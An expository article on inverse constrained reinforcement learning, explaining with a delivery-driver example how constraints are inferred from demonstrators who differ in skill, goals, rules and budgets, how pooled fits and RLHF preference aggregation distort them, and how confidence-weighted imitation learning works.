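# Learning constraints from demonstrators who differ in skill, goals and rules

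## Constraints, costs and the ways demonstrators differ

Constraint learning is a part of machine learning that infers, from recorded behaviour, what an agent must not do, or how much of it is tolerable. The recordings come from demonstrators, who are people or existing control policies whose behaviour respects the rule. The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward can easily express a task such as "get there quickly", which takes one line of code, but it is poorly suited to listing everything a sensible person would avoid while doing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the gap a car should keep when merging onto a motorway depends on speed, traffic and weather. That makes the gap hard to write down in advance.

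In an invented example, a delivery driver goes from a depot to the same customer every morning and can take one of three routes. The street past a primary school takes 10 minutes, the ring road 12 and a country road 15. The recordings show the driver taking the ring road every time, although it is two minutes slower than the street past the school.

### The constrained decision problem

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the van is), a set of actions (which way it turns), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, here minus one for every minute on the road. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one morning's trip.

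A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c and a budget ε. The cost function gives every state and action a number for how much it counts against the constraint. The budget is the amount of expected cumulative cost that the agent may run up. The agent then looks for the policy that

maximises E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε.

Suppose driving down the school street has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. With a budget of 0, the driver may never use the street, so the constraint is hard. With a budget of 0.2 and no discounting, the driver may use it on one morning in five. This is a soft constraint, which holds only on average, so a particular trip may have a cost of 1 if enough other trips have a cost of 0. Costs and budgets are meaningful only relative to each other, since doubling every cost and the budget leaves the same policies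 permissible.

Much of the theory works with a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Expected cumulative cost is then the sum of ρ(s, a) × c(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. So a driver's habits affect the cost only through how often the driver takes each action in each state, and the cost is linear in those frequencies.

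### Reading a constraint off a detour

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) solves the CMDP in reverse, inferring the constraint from the reward and the recordings. It first computes the best route under the reward alone, which is the school street. The recordings show that the driver avoids that street, so ICRL attributes the avoidance to a constraint and recomputes the best route with the street off limits. The new route, the ring road, matches the recordings, so the procedure stops. If the recordings had shown the driver on the country road instead, another round would have ruled out the ring road too.

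Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain when an action the expert never takes must be forbidden. If the action would earn more than the expert's own behaviour, it must violate the constraint, because otherwise the expert would not be optimal. If it would earn no more, its absence gives no reason to forbid it, just as no rule is needed to explain why the driver avoids a 15-minute road. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the expert being optimal for the reward the learner is using.

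One could also explain the detour with a penalty that subtracts a little over two minutes' worth of reward for using the school street. On this map, the penalty and the constraint predict the same route. But if roadworks add five minutes to the ring road, the penalty no longer outweighs the delay and the van goes past the school, while the constraint still keeps it away. Liu and colleagues work through a numerical case of this kind. Yue and colleagues show that the bound on the number of samples needed for learning is smaller for the penalty by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², but that the penalty can fail to keep an agent safe once the rewards or the dynamics change.

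### The likelihood and the greedy search

Real drivers are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs probabilities. The method as researchers now use it goes back to Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They took over the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that a demonstrator chooses among the allowed trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. For a set C of forbidden states and actions,

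P(trajectory | C) = exp(reward) × [trajectory avoids C] / Z(C).

The bracket equals 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in C and 0 if it does not. Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over all trajectories that avoid C, so that the probabilities add up to one. For the van, with reward equal to minus the minutes, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Route | Minutes | No constraint | School street forbidden | School street and country road forbidden |
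|---|---|---|---|---|
| School street | 10 | 0.876 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring road | 12 | 0.118 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Country road | 15 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0 |

Forbidding the school street makes each recorded trip about eight times as probable. Because the probabilities of independent trips multiply, ten such trips are about a billion times as probable with the constraint as without it. The rewards of the recorded trips do not depend on C, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by shrinking Z(C). It should therefore forbid the trajectories that an unconstrained driver would be most likely to take, without forbidding any of the recorded trips.

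The last column shows the danger in this, since forbidding the country road as well raises the likelihood to its maximum even though nothing suggests that such a rule exists. Scobee and Sastry note that with no limit on C, the best-scoring answer always forbids everything absent from the recordings. They therefore build the set greedily from candidates that each ban a single state, action or feature of the environment. Each round adds the candidate that removes the most remaining probability without ruling out any demonstration. The search stops when another ban would reduce the mismatch between predicted and recorded trajectories (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) by no more than a threshold. In the van's case, the first ban, on the school street, cuts the mismatch from 2.13 to 0.05. A second ban could remove only the remaining 0.05, which is below their threshold of 0.1, so the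 search would leave the country road open. The greedy set may not be the best of its size, but it always removes at least about 63% of the probability that the best one would remove.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the constraints the search found matched true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right-hand corner would rarely make that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry also analysed the paths of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, after learning a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The search located the obstacle but also wrongly marked three clear patches of floor as blocked.

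Their formula requires every demonstration to obey the constraint perfectly; otherwise, the learner may infer a weaker one. A single trip past the school makes the bracket zero and rules out the ban on the street, however many other trips detour around it. The formula is also exact only when each action has one possible outcome. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended it to uncertain outcomes and estimated the demonstrator's tolerance of risk together with the constraint.

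### From a list of bans to a learned function

Going through candidates one by one is hopeless when states are continuous, as a real car's position and speed are. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network. For each state and action the network gives a permissibility φ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the action is to be allowed there. The permissibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps, and it takes the place of the bracket in the likelihood. The direction in which to adjust the network is then

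(average of ∇ log φ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log φ over the current policy's trajectories).

Each update raises the permissibility φ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the learner goes under its current policy. Where both go, the changes cancel. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current φ and improving φ against the new policy. An extra term rewards values of φ near 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary.

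Anwar and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, including a four-legged one with 113 state dimensions that had to stay out of a region behind it. The learned policy did as well as the expert, as did a rival method based on imitation learning. The difference appeared only when the researchers applied the learned constraint to two other robots, a simple point and the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only their constraint let the new robots reach expert level, while the alternatives forbade so much that the robots could not do their tasks. Their method covered only hard constraints and needed a simulator.

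*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns constraints from safe demonstrations alone, without trial and error in the environment, though it still needs to know the reward. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions it inferred overlapped the true ones by an average of 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier offline method. Human demonstrations remain difficult to learn from. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) used 40 human demonstrations per task. On one navigation task, a tuned version of the permissibility method and a later probabilistic variant both had a safety cost of about 63 per episode, higher than the 49 of an agent trained with no constraint.

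Even with one flawless demonstrator, more than one constraint can explain the same behaviour. A ban on the one street and a ban on the school's whole neighbourhood explain the choice of the ring road equally well. Researchers usually choose the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, but this is a convention. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the ambiguity by choosing start and end points that make new demonstrations more informative.

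### Four reasons for the same detour

The discussion so far has assumed a single driver or several with identical objectives, as existing methods typically do, according to Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. But recordings from an open road mix cautious drivers with risk-takers, and lorries with vans and cars. The people in such a dataset can differ in skill, in goals, in the constraint they obey and in their budget, and any of these differences could explain why the van took the ring road.

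The plainest difference between demonstrators is skill. A trainee may take the ring road after missing the turning. The full maximum-entropy formula represents skill with a parameter, β, which multiplies the reward. A large β describes a near-perfect optimiser, and a β of zero describes someone choosing at random. When β is 0.25, a driver under no constraint takes the ring road on about 32% of trips, and each detour favours a ban on the school street by a factor of only 2.1, compared with 8 in the table above, where β is 1. A learner that assumes the trainee is as consistent as an expert will therefore greatly overestimate how strongly the wrong turnings indicate a ban.

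Drivers may also want different things. Suppose one driver likes to stop at a filling station on the ring road and values the stop at three minutes. The ring road is then the best route for this driver, and the model predicts that they will take it on 73% of trips even when every street is open. The detour seems to leave the driver worse off only because the learner has the wrong reward.

Sometimes demonstrators are subject to different constraints. A weight limit on the school street applies to a lorry but not to a car. Suppose both drivers have the same goal and drive equally well. The learner can correctly infer a ban from the lorry's detour, but it would be wrong to apply that ban to the car.

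Drivers with different budgets agree on what counts as a cost but differ in how much of it they may incur. Suppose two firms count trips past the school against their drivers, but one allows none and the other allows one in five. The second firm's driver also takes the ring road on four mornings out of five, and the recordings from those mornings look exactly like the first driver's.

More data from the same route may not show whether a driver is obeying a constraint or following a preference. A driver with a budget of 0.2 splits the trips 80 to 20 between the ring road and the school street, but so does an unconstrained driver who values something on the ring road at about 3.4 minutes. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as what the driver was there to do, or recordings of other journeys on which the two explanations predict different routes.

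The right method therefore depends on which of the four varies, and a method that suits one case can cause errors in another. Giving less weight to slow, erratic trips makes sense when skill varies, but the lorry's trips are also slow, and discounting them would cause the learner to miss the weight limit. Sorting drivers into groups and learning a constraint for each would preserve that limit, but with trainees it could turn a common mistake into a rule. If only goals vary, one constraint can apply to all drivers, provided the learner accounts for each driver's goal. If only budgets vary, the drivers can share a cost function, with a separate limit for each driver.

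## What one constraint fitted to everyone's data represents

A pooled fit is one constraint estimated from all the demonstrators' recordings as if a single person had produced them. In programs that copy behaviour directly, pooling can literally average the demonstrators' behaviour. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) describes a path-planning task with several efficient routes to the goal. A model that can represent only one behaviour, when fitted by maximum likelihood, blends these routes into a poor one that no demonstrator took. Other fitting methods make the model produce only one of the routes, which works but leaves no alternative if that route is blocked. Pooling affects constraints differently, and the effect depends on whether the constraint is a list of bans, a learned permissibility or a budget. The derivations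 for these three cases are new here and apply the published formulas to a mixed group of demonstrators.

Suppose a firm pools recordings of 100 drivers who all make the same delivery equally often. Seventy drive lorries, which the weight limit bars from the school street, and the other 30 drive cars, which can take any road. For simplicity, we ignore the country road, so the only routes are the ring road and the school street, a shortcut worth 2 more units of reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, a car driver takes the shortcut with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88, and a lorry driver never takes it.

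### Hard constraints: the laxest driver decides

In the likelihood that Scobee and Sastry use, one trip that breaks a candidate ban gives it zero likelihood, whoever made the trip. To put this generally, let Cₖ be the set of states and actions forbidden to demonstrator k, and let Vₖ be the set that appears in k's recordings. A ban on x can survive only if x lies outside every Vₖ. Now suppose that coverage is full, meaning that each demonstrator has at some point done everything the rules allow them to do. Then Vₖ is everything outside Cₖ, and the bans that can survive are those in

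C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C_K,

which are the prohibitions that every one of the K demonstrators obeys.

In the firm's data, the first car trip has an 88% chance of ruling out the ban on the school street. Once a car trip rules it out, the learner sends lorries down the street too. The proportion of lorry drivers to car drivers doesn't change the eventual result, which would be the same with 99 lorry drivers and one car driver as with 70 and 30.

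If the demonstrators' rules can be ordered so that each is a stricter version of the next, the pooled rule is the laxest demonstrator's. Otherwise, it can be laxer than anyone's. Suppose half the drivers may not use the school street because their lorries are too heavy, and the other half may not use a tunnel on the ring road because they carry fuel. Each group's recordings show it using the road that is closed to the other group, so the pooled fit leaves both roads open to everyone.

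Mistakes can remove a rule from the fitted constraint just as permission can. If all 100 drivers were in lorries but strayed into the school street by accident on 1% of trips, the fitted constraint would have a 37% chance of still including the ban after 100 trips and less than a 1% chance after 500. More recordings usually improve an estimate, but here they make the constraint looser, even though every driver was trying to obey the ban.

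With thin coverage, the learner can make the opposite error. If roadworks closed the school street while the firm was recording its cars, no car trip would contradict the ban, and the learner could apply it to cars as well. So a pooled list of bans depends heavily on which trips the firm recorded. Scobee and Sastry suggested that future work soften their requirement so that a learner could pick up rules that demonstrators generally respect. A learned permissibility softens it but has a different problem.

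### Learned permissibility: the fit matches the pooled frequency

A permissibility φ can take any value between 0 and 1, so one trip is no longer enough to determine it. Anwar and colleagues note that their update reaches zero when the average over the demonstrations equals the average over the model's trajectories. If each state-action pair has its own independent φ, the model must then visit each pair as often as the pooled demonstrations do. A neural network shares parameters across states, so it matches these frequencies only approximately.

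The pool takes the shortcut on 0.30 × 0.88 = 26% of trips. If the ring road has a permissibility of 1, the model reproduces that rate when

φe² / (φe² + 1) = 0.264,

which gives φ = 0.049. In the maximum-entropy formula, a permissibility multiplies exp(reward), so it has the same effect as subtracting −log φ from the reward. The pooled fit is therefore equivalent to a penalty of about 3.02 on a shortcut that is worth 2.

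Nobody in the firm drives according to such a penalty. The lorry drivers have an absolute ban and the car drivers have no rule at all. The fit hides this as long as the journey stays the same, but the error appears when the advantage of the shortcut changes, for instance because traffic slows the ring road by another three minutes:

| Advantage of the shortcut | Lorry drivers take it | Car drivers take it | All drivers together | Pooled learner takes it |
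|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 0% | 88% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 0% | 99% | 30% | 88% |

At an advantage of 5, the learner drives past the school on 88% of trips, although 70% of the demonstrators never would. At an advantage of 0, it is stricter than the group and much stricter than the car drivers. It predicts the group's behavior correctly only at the advantage it was fitted on, and even there it doesn't match any individual driver.

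These figures assume that the policy follows the maximum-entropy formula exactly. The program that Anwar and colleagues ran updates the policy differently. It gives each action a violation score of 1 − φ and keeps the average score below a small limit. If that limit is 0.01, the policy can take the shortcut on 26% of trips only if 1 − φ is about 0.038, so training would settle at a permissibility of about 0.96, ignoring the extra term that favours values near 1. If the advantage then rose to 5, the limit would still hold the learner to 26%. The same recordings can therefore yield a permissibility of 0.05 or 0.96, depending on how the program turns permissibility into behaviour. The second version avoids the jump to 88%, but the lorry would still break the weight limit by passing the school on about a quarter of its trips.

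Experiments with contaminated recordings also show that violations in the data weaken what a program learns. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained several methods on demonstrations from a simulated running robot that had to stay out of the area behind it. They inserted random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the training trajectories broke the rule at some point. As that share grew, the learned policies violated the true constraint more often and collected less reward before doing so. Performance fell most for two methods that train a classifier to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's. The maximum-entropy permissibility method was the most robust, but it too became much worse at 80%, and even with clean demonstrations it broke the constraint in 40% of test runs on this robot. Because the violations were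 random, the experiment measures the effect of error rather than the effect of some demonstrators deliberately following another rule.

### Budgets: the fit is the mean of what everyone spent

For a soft constraint, pooling does produce an average in the ordinary sense. Let the cost be the number of minutes a driver spends above the speed limit on a trip. One group of drivers has a budget of 1 minute per trip on average and another has a budget of 6, and both use their budgets in full. The firm has 70 trajectories from the first group and 30 from the second. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, and the pool's occupancy measure is the weighted mean of the two groups' measures, so the pooled budget is

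(70 × 1 + 30 × 6) / 100 = 2.5.

The pooled budget is neither group's rule. An agent that follows it spends two and a half times as long above the limit as the first group may, and less than half as long as the second group may. The pooled budget also depends on how many trajectories each group supplied. If the second group had supplied 60 trajectories instead of 30, the budget would rise to 3.3, even though neither group's rule had changed.

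The average is the right estimate when there is one budget. A driver whose trips use 1 minute on some days and 6 on others can still obey a budget of 2.5 minutes per trip on average. The average becomes a problem when the variation is between drivers rather than within each driver's record.

The cost function may be unknown as well. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, fix the budget in advance and learn only the costs. Their method repeatedly finds the best policy under the current costs, then raises the costs of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrations' average cost within the budget. With mixed demonstrators, only the average over the whole pool has to stay within the budget. In the speeding example, if the pool's average cost equals the fixed budget, the strict drivers use 40% of it and the lax drivers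 240%. The lax drivers then appear to break the limit habitually, although it never applied to them, and the strict drivers appear to leave most of their allowance unused.

An agent with a budget of 2.5 minutes could copy the pool by driving like the strict group on 70% of trips and like the lax group on 30%. Its best possible reward is therefore at least as high as the pool's, and often higher, because it can use the 2.5 minutes wherever they save the most time. A learner can match the pool's average cost exactly and still drive in a way that neither group does. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method recovers the expert's behaviour, but the proof assumes that there is a single expert policy and that no other policy achieves the same reward. A mixture of two groups does not generally satisfy this assumption.

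### Comparisons instead of demonstrations: the Borda count

Researchers have proved a related result for preference learning, in which people choose between pairs of options and a program fits a utility, a score for how good each option is. Language-model developers use this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters compare a chatbot's answers and the developers train the chatbot towards answers with a high fitted utility. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of choosing a over b as

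exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this model yields when the answers depend on something the program cannot observe, which they call hidden context. This may be who is answering, the standard that person is applying, or plain inconsistency. They proved that the fitted utility ranks the options by Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability that an option beats another, taken over all the other options and everyone who answers.

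The proof uses the same kind of matching as the permissibility example. Without regularisation, the best-fitting model predicts exactly as many wins for each option as it actually had. An option's predicted wins rise with its utility, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher utility. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that the result describes the limit of infinitely many comparisons, with a utility function flexible enough to score every option separately.

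Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count can be written as an average of percentiles. The fit averages an option's position in each person's own ranking. This loses information that is important for constraints, because an option at the bottom of someone's ranking gets the same percentile whether that person finds it slightly worse than the rest or considers it forbidden.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two options. For 70% of people, the first option is better by 1 unit, while for the other 30% it is worse by M. When M is very large, people in the majority choose the first option 73% of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so it is chosen in 0.70 × 0.73 = 51% of all comparisons. The pooled utility therefore ranks it first, however large M becomes. A very large M amounts to a prohibition, so a rule that 30%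 of people hold absolutely is overridden by a mild preference of the other 70%. With hard constraints, by contrast, one dissenter can remove a rule that 99 people obey.

Average utility would respond to M, but Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no procedure can always recover even the ordering of the options by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also showed that the pooled ordering agrees with average utility, under mild conditions, if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. This is a fair description of raters who are merely careless, but not of raters who object to particular options.

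Their main experiment used a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the pooled data do not show which standard applied to each pair. The researchers trained one utility function on each half and one on everything, then tested all three on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The function trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the pooled one in 25.1%. On ordinary questions, however, the harmlessness function scored the more helpful answer higher only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 68.2% for the pooled function.

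Their remedy, distributional preference learning, fits a range of possible utilities to each answer instead of a single number. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because the two halves of the data conflict on it. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of the range reduced the share of harmful choices to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low end of the range, since the same version chose the harmful reply in 32.1% of pairs when answers were ranked by average utility, more often than the ordinary pooled function. The 13.4% is well above the 3.7% for the function trained on the harmlessness half alone. The test covers only the fitted utilities, since the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

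*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate utility, follows the Borda count too. Because the count depends on which alternatives an option is compared with, the way researchers sample the pairs can change the winner, even with infinite data. In one example, raising the share of a third option from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. In another, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda count ranks medium first even though it has the lowest average utility. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an option can beat every other head-to-head and still not be the Borda winner.

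*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the result can get by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the trained policy in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio is at least about β, the parameter for how consistently people choose the option they prefer. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, lowers the ratio to about β/2. When training must also keep the policy close to its starting point, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β or without limit.

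Aouad and colleagues explain part of this loss. When the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit is an average of people's preferences weighted by the variance of each person's answers, so decisive people count for less than people who waver. They propose replacing it with the sign estimator, which scores a utility function only by how many choices it predicts correctly. If people's deviations from the average are symmetric, this recovers the ordering by average utility. In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help the 30% in the example with M, because their preferences make the distribution lopsided and the sign estimator's ordering matches that of the 51%.

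Pooling preserves a prohibition much better when everyone shares it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) considers people with different goals who all give unsafe actions the same large penalty. If the penalty outweighs anything a person could gain from their own goals, everyone ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, and so does the pooled utility. But a large enough majority can still determine how the pooled utility ranks the safe trajectories.

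Other researchers abandon the single utility. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, argue that averaging gives inaccurate rewards for subgroups, so they add an unobserved variable to represent each user. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate objectives and looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgements about humanitarian aid, combines several sets of priorities according to observed characteristics, because a single reward fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

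The Borda theorem is about comparisons and does not by itself cover constraints learned from demonstrations, but the same mechanism applies in both settings. The program reproduces the frequencies in the pooled data, which need not match those of any one person.

### Signs of a bad pooled fit

A permissibility fit matches the overall frequency by construction, so comparing overall frequencies cannot reveal the problem. In the delivery example, the pooled learner takes the shortcut on 26% of trips, which is exactly the drivers' overall rate. The problem shows in how the errors are distributed across drivers.

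One check is to compute the likelihood of each driver's own record. Under the pooled fit, the average log-likelihood of a trip is −0.31 for a lorry driver and −1.21 for a car driver. Fitting each group separately would give 0 and −0.37. Over ten trips, a typical car driver's record is about 4,600 times less probable under the pooled fit than under the separate one, while for a lorry driver the factor is only about 20. The comparison with a separate fit is necessary because some people are harder to predict under either fit. It should also use trips kept out of the fitting, since two models will nearly always fit the data they were fitted to better than one.

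Another check is whether the errors depend on who is driving. Suppose each driver makes ten trips. If all 100 drivers took the shortcut 26% of the time, about five would avoid it on all ten trips by chance. In this pool, at least 70 do. For a budget, the same check uses each driver's average cost. The averages would cluster around 1 and 6, with hardly any near the pooled figure of 2.5.

Neither check works if the firm has only one trip from each driver or has removed the names. If 26 of 100 trips go past the school, the drivers could then equally well be a mixed group or a uniform one. Even a little information about identity helps. For data made up of comparisons, Shirali and colleagues designed an improved version of DPO that needs only pairs of answers known to come from the same person.

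An intermediate permissibility is a weaker sign, because it can mean that only some drivers face a ban, that every driver treats the street as undesirable, or that the network had too little data. "Intermediate" also has no fixed numerical meaning, since the same recordings produced values of 0.05 and 0.96. Under the exact maximum-entropy formula, it is more useful to compare the penalty, −log φ, with the rewards at stake. A penalty of 3.02 for a shortcut worth 2 is too small to be a ban.

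Refitting the penalty on other journeys can distinguish between these explanations. If all drivers shared the same dislike of the school street, the fitted penalty would be about 3.02 whatever the shortcut was worth. In the mixed group, it rises to 5.86 when the shortcut is worth 5, because the lorry drivers still refuse to take it. A penalty that rises with the shortcut's value suggests that at least some drivers are banned from the street.

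When the constraint is a list of bans, the warning sign is a mismatch between the model and the recordings that no remaining candidate ban can reduce. Once a car trip has ruled out the ban on the shortcut, the model predicts the shortcut on 88% of trips, but it appears in only 26% of the recordings. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and recorded trips is 1.02, well above the 0.1 improvement that Scobee and Sastry require before adding a constraint. Only the ban on the shortcut would reduce the divergence, and it has zero likelihood because of the car trip. It is worth finding out whose trips rule out such a ban. Here they all come from the same 30 people.

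Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a cruder indicator for comparison data that doesn't record who made each comparison. It is the share of the variation in fitted utility that the options themselves account for, with the rest attributed to hidden context. In one version of their method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Showing that 0.53 was low required the values for the separate datasets, which a firm with only pooled data would not have.

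These signs show that the demonstrators differ, but not why. Thirty drivers who keep turning into the school street may be exempt from the weight limit, or may be trainees who keep missing the ring road. The recordings could look the same in both cases.

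## Weighting demonstrations by estimated skill

If the drivers who keep turning into the school street are trainees who have missed the ring road, their trips should count for less than an expert's. A confidence weight, a number that sets how much a demonstration counts in training, is meant to achieve this. With a weight wᵢ on trajectory i, the learner maximises

Σ wᵢ log P(trajectoryᵢ)

instead of the unweighted sum. A weight of 2 has the same effect as recording the trip twice, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting it. "Confidence" here means an estimate of quality, not a statistical guarantee.

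Researchers developed these weights for imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy demonstrated behaviour, usually without knowing the reward. The main methods appeared between 2019 and 2025, and the later ones need less information about who is skilled. They are all meant to produce a policy that performs well, whereas constraint learning is meant to identify what is forbidden.

### Confidence predicted from a labelled sample

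Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, treat a dataset as a mixture. A share α of the state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest come from worse ones. A labeller gives some of the pairs a confidence q(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. Labels of this kind can be cheaper than good demonstrations, because a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it. By Bayes' rule, the occupancy measure of the optimal policy is then

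ρ_optimal(s, a) = (q(s, a) / α) × ρ_pool(s, a).

So each pair needs a weight of q/α. If a third of the data is optimal, a pair with a confidence of 0.9 counts 2.7 times and a pair with a confidence of 0.1 counts 0.3 times.

Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), begins by training a classifier to predict the missing confidences. Let g be the classifier's score for a pair and ℓ a loss that is small when its argument is large, such as log(1 + exp(−z)). The natural loss for a labelled pair is qℓ(g) + (1 − q)ℓ(−g), which equals q[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g). The last term contains no label, so the classifier can learn from the unlabelled pairs as well. It minimises

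(average of q[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] over labelled pairs) + (average of ℓ(−g) over all pairs).

The second step is a weighted form of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D estimates how likely a pair is to have come from the learner rather than from the demonstrators, and the policy earns more reward for pairs that look like the demonstrators'. With the weights included, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

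E_policy[log D] + E_pool[(q/α) log(1 − D)].

Any mistake in the predicted confidences carries over into the second step. The other method, IC-GAIL, avoids this by doing without the classifier. It leaves the bad pairs in the demonstrations and adds the same proportion of bad pairs to the learner's side, so that the two sides match only when the learner's own behaviour is optimal. Labelled pairs weighted by 1 − q stand in for the bad ones, and the objective becomes

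E_pool[log(1 − D)] + α E_policy[log D] + E_labelled[(1 − q) log D].

When α is small, the learner's own behaviour hardly affects this objective and training is slow. In Wu and colleagues' experiments α was about a third, but they weighted the learner's term by 0.7 instead of α. Although this biases the objective, the method still came close to the optimal policy on four tasks.

The experiments used simulated robots. One optimal policy and two partly trained ones supplied equal numbers of pairs, and a classifier, standing in for a human labeller, assigned confidences to a random 20% of them. Both methods did much better than GAIL trained on all the data without weights, and they also beat GAIL trained on the labelled pairs alone, with or without weights. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but ended up with better policies. Adding random noise to the confidences made little difference on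 the one task where Wu and colleagues tried it. But random noise is a mild test because its errors tend to cancel out, unlike those of a labeller who consistently mistakes a driver's speed for quality.

### Weights learned from a few rankings

A cautious labeller may give the same demonstration less confidence than an optimistic one would. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, make this objection to labelled confidences and ask only for a ranking of a few trajectories from best to worst. Their method, CAIL, learns a weight w for every state-action pair while it learns the policy. If θ stands for the parameters of the imitation model, each round makes three updates:

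θ′ = θ − μ ∇L_in(θ, w)

w ← w − η ∇L_out(θ′)

θ ← θ − μ ∇L_in(θ, w)

The first line is a trial step that imitates the demonstrations under the current weights. The second line checks the result against the ranking and changes the weights in whichever direction would have improved it. The third line repeats the imitation step with the new weights and keeps the result. The inner loss L_in comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that also recovers a reward function. The outer loss L_out adds up, over all pairs of ranked trajectories,

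max(0, recovered reward of the worse − recovered reward of the better),

apart from a small smoothing term. A demonstration therefore gains weight if imitating it helps the model put the ranked trajectories in the right order. Zhang and colleagues proved that the outer loss never rises, provided that the steps are small enough and that the two losses pull the model in sufficiently similar directions.

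Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on two simulated control tasks and on a simulated and a real robot arm that had to carry a bottle round an obstacle. They ranked 5% of the trajectories (10 of 200). On a reaching task, CAIL scored −7.8, compared with −23.1 for 2IWIL, −25.9 for AIRL without weights and −4.3 for the best available policy. With only two ranked trajectories, CAIL scored −8.0. On a four-legged walking robot, CAIL earned 3,826 and 2IWIL 3,474, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The comparison also put 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because it needs real confidence labels and was given evenly spaced numbers derived from the ranking.

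### Skill estimated from names alone

The next methods ask only who produced each demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that each person mixes one shared expert policy π with random choice. Their method, ILEED, gives demonstrator i an expertise xᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 in state s. When there are n possible actions, the probability of action a is

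xᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − xᵢ(s)) / n.

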